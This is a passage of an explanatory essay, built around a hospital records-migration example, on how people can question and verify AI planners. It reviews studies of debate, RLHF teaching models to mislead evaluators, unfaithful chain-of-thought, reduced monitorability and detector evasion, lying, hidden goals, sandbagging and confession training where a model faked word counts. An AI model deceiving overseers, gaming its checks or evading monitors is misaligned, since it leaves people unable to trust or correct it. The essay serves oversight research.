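If one plan in ten were flawed and the head of records did as well as the judges who questioned GPT-4o, her questions would reduce the chance that a plan she approved was flawed only from 10 to 7.7 per cent. If she did as well as those who questioned GPT-4 about stories, that chance would fall below 2 per cent. The three rows differ in the task and the judges as well as the adviser, so they don't show that newer models are harder to question.

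The last column is probably optimistic, because it assumes judges would be as suspicious of an adviser who is right nine times in ten as they were of one who lied half the time. People who expect a good plan may ask fewer questions. The results for open consultancy also suggest that sincere mistakes are harder to catch than lies the adviser was assigned to tell.

Questioning can lower overall accuracy. With the GPT-4o figures and an adviser that is wrong 10 per cent of the time (w = 10 per cent), the judge would be right 79 per cent of the time, while someone who always agreed with the adviser would be right 90 per cent. The judge would do worse by rejecting right answers, which a hospital may mind less than approving a flawed plan.

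### Whether the questions themselves help

Most of these experiments compare an adviser with no adviser, or one adviser with two, and few vary the questions. Khan and colleagues partly did so, by having some human judges ask their own questions and giving others a finished transcript. In debate, the finished transcripts contained no questions from a judge, yet the two groups of judges were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the argument towards whatever is still unclear.

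For consultancy, Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between sessions that used finished transcripts, in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions, and sessions in which people asked their own. This suggests that people were no better than a language model at questioning the consultant, but it doesn't show what would have happened without any questions.

Results from model judges are mixed. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges became more accurate in consultancy as the number of rounds rose to six. They believed both honest and dishonest consultants less, and the researchers think the extra questions made them less inclined to defer to the consultant. Kenton and colleagues cut the number of rounds from three to one and found no significant effect. Much of the benefit of consultancy may therefore come from hearing the adviser's evidence, with follow-up questions adding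 little.

The judges in these experiments could ask for another quotation or argument, but none of them could test an answer outside the conversation. The head of records can, because she can ask for a number that a technician will measure on Thursday.

Using several judges is an easier improvement. When Khan and colleagues pooled the answers of people who had judged the same debate question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. Pooling also improved people's results in consultancy. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting after debates raised group accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent, while a group discussion afterwards did not raise it further. The hospital could therefore have several people question the planner separately and record their verdicts before they talk to each other. This helps less if the planner's answer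 misleads all of them in the same way.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The advisers in these experiments had instructions to argue for wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models that had no instructions to mislead anyone. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs, using RLHF with a score that imitated human approval. They then compared how well people judged the models' work from before and after this training.

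For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was correct. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The evaluators could not question the models.

| Task and source of the training score | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
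| Stories, people's ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, chatbot users' general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 percentage points |

After the training, evaluators approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. On the stories, the trained model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made its false arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' tests even when partly wrong.

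This is an experimental example of the problem Yudkowsky expected from selecting plans for approval. The programming score was deliberately crude, since a program earned full marks by passing the two easiest tests. However, Wen and colleagues had first watched evaluators and found that they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The crude score matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched each other. If the head of records always checks the number of records and the time of the backup, training on her approval could produce plans that get only those two things right.

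Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that ordinary training can have this effect than of the effect's size today. The time limits also matter, because a hospital has longer than ten minutes. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of training by debate that had differing results. In one, debate training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less exploitation of the training score than a standard method that uses an AI system's feedback.

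### What persuasion means for reviewing a plan

An adviser can change someone's mind without lying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the human experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

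The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can provide quickly. After coaching, the human experts did as well as an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. The head of records could therefore ask for short answers and read them at her own pace. She would lose some useful detail, but could ask for it one item at a time.

These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up closer to the truth. A persuasive planner with a sound plan would help its user make the right decision. The results suggest that feeling convinced is weak evidence that a plan is sound, especially after a long and fluent answer. They don't show that planners try to persuade their users, or that a good argument could change what a technician finds when measuring the disks.

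Checking each claim for accuracy would not remove the problem. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's views even though 95.7 per cent of its claims scored above the study's threshold for accuracy. Earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and instructions also produced less accurate claims. If newer systems can persuade with mostly true statements, their omissions matter more. The planner could make forty correct statements about the weekend and never mention the drug codes. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive, so a warning may help.

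It is unclear whether knowing the user well would make an AI planner much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects from personalisation. The studies defined personalisation differently.

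### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations from AI advisers so often fail to improve people's decisions. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, so making the system's reasoning easier to understand does not help by itself. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

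By this standard, the hospital's list of batch times is a useful explanation, but an account of why the pharmacy software should handle Sunday's load is useful only if somebody can test the software.

The experiments with stories partly support the theory. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguing freely made it easier for the adviser with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. In a survey of 16 human judges, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations.

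In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters quoted less of the story per round than consultants did, yet judges were more accurate after debates than after consultations. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent has failed to refute it. If so, a judge can benefit from an explanation without verifying it personally, as long as someone else has a reason to attack it.

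People also sometimes benefit from advice they probably can't verify in full. Of the judges who started with a wrong answer about COVID-19 and had an adviser arguing for the right one, 75 per cent changed their minds. But the same openness let wrong advisers talk other judges out of right answers. An explanation that nobody verifies can therefore improve a decision, but only if the adviser is usually right, and the user needs some other way to find out how often it is.

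### Review at work

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can easily check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a long-term study of a company with a mandate to double its developers' output. Developers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before the change takes effect. Reviewing finished code differs from approving a plan, but it gives some idea of how closely people check AI work when they have other things to do.

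*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 per cent of the requests had traceable signs of AI-written code. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the requests without such signs, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

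The drop was much larger among contributors the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who each run many agents. Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Where reviews continued, people wrote less. By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level on AI requests and to 46 per cent on other requests. Fewer comments might mean better code, but the decline on both kinds of request also fits with reviewers having less time.

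*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review, and suggests that these may mainly have been easy tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. People may therefore check AI code more thoroughly when they review it, but let much of it through without a review.

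The rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, shows what a team can use to check an AI's work when reading all of it is impractical. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to do much of the translation from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 27 working weeks to read that many lines.

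Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours before any code existed, which is close to questioning a planner about its plan. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that the project also used trial runs, which test what the code does, and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in the work. Neither check requires anyone to follow how the model wrote the code.

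Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code, its coding assistant, on 17 June 2026. Sumner says it started 10 per cent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison's own copy of Claude Code had a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the claim that the new version was in use. So few complaints from so many users suggest that there was no common, obvious fault, but they are weaker evidence against rare faults or security holes. Sumner also has an interest in the success of his employer's model.

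The hospital could use much of this method, including a trial run on copied data and a second team that looks for flaws. The last step would be riskier for the hospital. If the new Bun had crashed, Anthropic could have put the old version back into Claude Code, but by the time a hospital finds a wrong drug code in use, a patient may already have been harmed.

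## Whether today's systems answer truthfully about their own plans and actions

A trial run tests a plan without relying on the planner, but only the planner can tell the head of records why the maternity records move first, whether the search turned up a risk that the plan leaves out, or what the planner would do if the copying fell behind.

A false answer about a plan could have different causes. The planner may lack the information, it may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the plan, or it may have the correct answer and conceal it. The questioner would read much the same confident sentence in each case, but the remedies differ. Further questioning won't produce information the planner lacks, and a planner that can describe itself accurately may still conceal the answer.

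### What a model can report about its internal states

Conversation alone can't show whether a model describes itself accurately, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by putting a known state into a model and then asking about it. To get the state for "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

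An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, and then named the concept correctly. A model that wrote "dust" first could have noticed that the word was out of place and inferred the injection from its own text. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

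The model could sometimes report a fact about its own state, but usually it did not. For example, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Vague questions worked less well. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

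In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer depended on its internal record, but a false record was enough to make it claim an intention.

Researchers have since found similar abilities in open models, whose internals anyone can study. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report that such models can notice an injection but not identify it, and then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that explaining to a 32-billion-parameter model how it might have access to its earlier states raised detection to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by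 only 0.6 percentage points.

Training may also discourage accurate answers. In an experiment described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 per cent of injections with no false alarms. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal pattern linked to refusals. The model then detected 63.8 per cent of injections, with a false alarm rate of 7.3 per cent.

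If half of all trials contained an injection, every "yes" from the original model would be right, but 47 per cent of its "no" answers would be wrong. After the change, about 10 per cent of "yes" answers and 28 per cent of "no" answers would be wrong. So the original model's "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but its "no" is almost no evidence against one. If planners behave similarly, the head of records should give much more weight to an admission of a problem than to a denial.

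These results may only show that models notice when something is odd, which is simpler than self-knowledge. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points to evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulation of the text they have read.

There is also evidence that an internal state can affect what a model does without affecting what it reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes tests of an internal pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read it at the point where the answer formed. With training, the model could name the pattern without error. Without that training, none of the ways of asking produced more reports than comparable trials without the pattern, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A planner's latent knowledge of a bad drug code might likewise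 affect the schedule without appearing in its answers.

All these experiments use artificial states, so their results may not apply to facts that a planner has worked out for itself. Many questions about a plan also require no self-knowledge. For example, the planner only has to read its schedule to say which batches move on Sunday.

### Predicting its own behaviour

The head of records may want to know whether the planner would skip some checks to finish by Monday. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-prediction in nine language models, three of them both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model behaved in a certain way in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. One of their nine evaluations measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, across different school and university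 subjects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

They scored the predictions by their correlation, r, with the real rates. An r of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real rates, and an r of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

| Source of the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
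| The model on itself, with its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, reading the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers seemed to reflect some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but very little of how the models themselves differ from other systems. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about the model itself instead of AI agents in general, the answers mainly became more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate means harm, the predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when the model could see the exact questions.

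Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not clearly do better. However, the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement, and the researchers ran the models only with low-effort reasoning.

Earlier studies had conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from a record of what it had done. The first model was more accurate, which suggests it had information the record lacked. But Song and colleagues asked models about grammar and found that a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' answers did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage in that kind of test to similarity between models.

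Training a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior. This happened when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on the models' own records, and as a result the models partly described how they had behaved before the training.

The head of records might therefore do better to ask what a capable AI system would do if the copying fell behind, rather than what this one would do. The answer would be about as accurate and less flattering. A rehearsal with a deliberate delay would be better evidence, but only if it closely resembled the real weekend, because behaviour in newly invented scenarios predicted the measured rates poorly in the study (average r of 0.14). She could also have technicians carry out the approved steps, so that she wouldn't need to predict what the system would do.

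### Reasons that played no part in the decision

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that in fact produced the output. To test this, researchers plant a factor. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. The acknowledgement rate is

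(switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

If a hint changes a model's answer on 200 questions and the model mentions the hint in 40 of its explanations, it discloses the hint 20 per cent of the time. The other 160 explanations may contain only true statements and still omit the hint that changed the answer.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) traces this work to Turpin and colleagues, who suggested a wrong answer to models or reordered the answer options. These changes influenced the models' answers without a corresponding change in their stated reasoning.

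In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models mentioned the hints in only a minority of cases, below 20 per cent according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are still substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion.

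Models may acknowledge some kinds of hint far more often than others. *Lie to Me* also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If planners follow the same pattern, users will hear more about the influences a planner resisted or treated as unreliable than about those that helped it.

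In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed models several questions with a star beside the right answer, then a question with the star beside a wrong answer. One question asked how best to record the number, size and weight of fish. Without the star, the model chose "a chart". With it, the model chose "a graph" and falsely said it did so because graphs suit quantitative comparisons. In one family of models, the rate of such false explanations rose from 51 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 78 per cent at 27 billion.

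The model may not have been hiding anything. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that one process may produce the answer based on the star while another writes an explanation from the text of the question. If no information passes between them, the explanation can't mention the star. They did not examine the model's internals to check this. People also invent plausible reasons for their choices and can fail to notice when an experimenter swaps what they chose for something else.

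Other tests alter the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, the written steps probably did not produce it. The results varied between models and tasks, so a planner's written reasoning might determine its decisions about batches but not its decisions about staffing.

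The head of records can test the planner's stated reasons herself. If the planner says it put maternity first because the ward has the fewest admissions at night, she can give fresh copies of the planner the same task with more night admissions in maternity. If the order stays the same, the stated reason was probably not decisive. She needs several copies with and without the change, since the order may vary between runs anyway. Hopkins and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether a user's opinion changed a model's answer. Some answers changed at random, so counting every change as a response to the user exaggerated the effect.

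A false reason for a plan doesn't make the plan unsafe. It matters most when the person checking the plan would otherwise rely on that reason as evidence, for example if the planner says it chose a schedule because the schedule protects patients.

### Whether written reasoning still reveals misbehaviour

Some developers have another program read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A model's *monitorability* is how well this works. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, treats monitorability as how much incriminating information the reasoning contains, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*.

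On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes avoid detection. The system card described the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

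OpenAI adds that its findings on avoiding detection come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors. The company found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both changes can happen together and still leave more misbehaviour undetected. If a model misbehaves in m tasks and its reasoning reveals a share d of those cases, the number that the monitor misses is

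m × (1 − d).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and its written reasoning reveals the misbehaviour in 90 per cent of them, so 10 go undetected. If a newer model misbehaves in 50 tasks but its reasoning reveals only 70 per cent, 15 go undetected. Some of the drop in flags could also come from misbehaviour being harder to detect in the reasoning, rather than from better behaviour, if the system that raises the flags relies partly on that reasoning.

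Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might take the method further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

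This makes the planner's notes a poor basis for the hospital's approval. A note such as "pharmacy index may not finish in time" would still be a good reason to stop, but if she finds no such note, she learns less than she would have with an older model.

### Keeping to a false account

A wrong answer is a lie only if the model believes something else. To test for lies, researchers ask a question neutrally and record the answer, then ask it again in a situation that encourages a different answer, such as when the model is playing a company's spokesperson. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) used this method and found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

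Hopkins and colleagues built 12 settings of this kind and collected about 200,000 examples. Lie rates ranged from 20.1 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 41.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, and larger models did not consistently lie less. Models sometimes repeated a false answer when the researchers challenged it in the same conversation. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the situations to produce lies. Lies were hard to label even with the neutral answers available, and a second check changed about a quarter of the labels.

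*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, argues that many models that researchers have trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the words by reflex. The paper surveys seven families of such models and finds only limited evidence for the supposed beliefs in most of them. If a detector fails on one of these models, there may have been no lie to find, and if it succeeds, it may have learned to recognise something other than lying. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new test models and checked what they believed by reading their written reasoning.

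### Asking whether an answer was a lie

The simplest way to detect a lie is to ask another question. Hopkins and colleagues gave models a transcript and asked whether the assistant in it had lied. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on Claude models in five settings. Two settings used the released Claude Sonnet 3.7 without further training. The other three used a model the researchers had trained to lie or withhold information.

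| Detector | AUROC | Had the researchers trained the model to lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, asked about its own answers | 0.98–0.99 | No |
| Gemma-3-27B, asked about its own answers | 0.46–0.80 | No |
| Gemma-3, trained as a detector, on kinds of lie it had seen | 0.95 | No |
| The same detector, on other kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 | No |
| Claude models, asked about their own statements | 0.82 | In three of five settings |
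| The same models after honesty training | 0.88 | In three of five settings |

Even in the settings where nobody had trained the model to lie, the researchers created the pressure to lie. A detector may also have an easy task when it can read the instructions behind a lie, but the head of records would have no such instructions to read.

Training the Gemma detector on more kinds of lies did not help it detect new kinds. It seems to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lies, so a detector that catches a model pretending to be incapable may miss one that conceals a fact. Hopkins and colleagues did find that models were better at detecting lies when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether "you" had.

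An AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get. Suppose that the suspicion scores of lies and true answers each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the user sets the detector to flag 5 per cent of true answers. If A is the AUROC and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the share of lies it catches is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(A) − 1.645).

A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 90 per cent of lies, compared with 51 per cent for an AUROC of 0.88 and 24 per cent for 0.75. If one answer in ten were a lie, the chance that an unflagged answer was a lie would fall from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent with the 0.88 detector, but only to 8.1 per cent with the 0.75 one. Running the detector again would not catch the lies it always misses, so these set a minimum level of risk, as concealed flaws do.

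### Training models to be honest

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers more honest by training the models on conversations unrelated to the five test settings. In one, a car adviser has told a driver that grinding brakes are normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the adviser admits that it played down a serious danger. The researchers used no examples of lies or honest answers from the test settings, because developers usually can't check an answer when they most need it to be honest.

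Average honesty rose from 27 to 52 per cent, and to 65 per cent with added prompts that encouraged honesty. More complicated methods, such as adding noise to a model's activity or reading its beliefs from its internals, did worse than simple training and prompting.

Two of the test models had secrets that an investigator might look for. One followed a hidden instruction and denied having one. Its honesty reached roughly 80 per cent with the best method. The other had a hidden goal of pleasing the system that scored its training, which led it, for example, to put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. When the researchers asked about its goals, its honesty reached only 36 per cent with training and 10 per cent with prompting. They could not be sure how well the model knew its own goal, so some of these failures may reflect ignorance rather than concealment.

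The researchers also found that false alarms can make a follow-up question less informative. One model had learned to hold back its ability in mathematics. After it gave a solution, the researchers had it write the user's next message. In that message, the model pointed out an error after 77 per cent of its wrong solutions, but also after 40 per cent of its correct ones. If one plan in ten were flawed and a planner's admissions were equally unreliable, an admission would raise the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent, and no admission would lower it to 4 per cent.

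Developers of Chinese language models have trained them to censor political topics. Marks and Nanda (2026) report that Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information. Researchers can therefore use these models to test honesty methods and lie detectors on dishonesty that arose outside a safety experiment, though only on a narrow range of topics.

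A developer could also use a lie detector during training and penalise whatever it flags. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Deception fell when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from examples it had not produced itself, and the training kept it close to its original behaviour. With a weak detector, a developer could end up with a planner whose lies are harder to find.

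### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer itself. After a model answers, it is asked for a *confession*, a report that lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and what the model was unsure about. A separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

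In one test, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, whatever their real length. It then wrote in its confession that the letter had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that encouraged bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That appears to be a share of all answers, not of the answers that broke the rules. If v is the share that broke the rules, the share of violations that went unconfessed is

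4.4% / v.

The head of records would have an 8.8 per cent chance of hearing about a particular violation if half the answers broke the rules, but a 44 per cent chance if one in ten did. The average alone therefore doesn't show what that chance is.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess even if it can fool the judge. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, and the judge accepts an honest one more than half the time, honesty gets more reward on average. Honesty is also often easier, because the model can point to its shortcut for the judge to confirm.

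In an experiment that supported this, researchers trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words and graded both answers and confessions. The model learned to cheat in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures. The cheating developed during training, so nobody had to write the lies, although the researchers had chosen a judge the model could exploit.

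Later tests gave more mixed results. Barak and colleagues found that confession training generally made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, and that false admissions were uncommon even before it. But confessions got worse on a test of whether models would deliberately underperform. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain why it gave them. Confessions were also often less useful than the chain of thought for discovering whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer.

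OpenAI found that, unlike reading the reasoning, they still worked when a model wrote no chain of thought, so they may remain useful if models like Astra reveal less of their reasoning.

The hospital could ask for such a report before anyone approves the planner's proposed schedule. An honest report might state that the plan meets the Monday deadline but that the planner has not confirmed whether doctors can read allergies in a half-copied batch. The technicians would then know what to test. But most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's study happened because the model was genuinely confused, and more honesty would not fix that. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.
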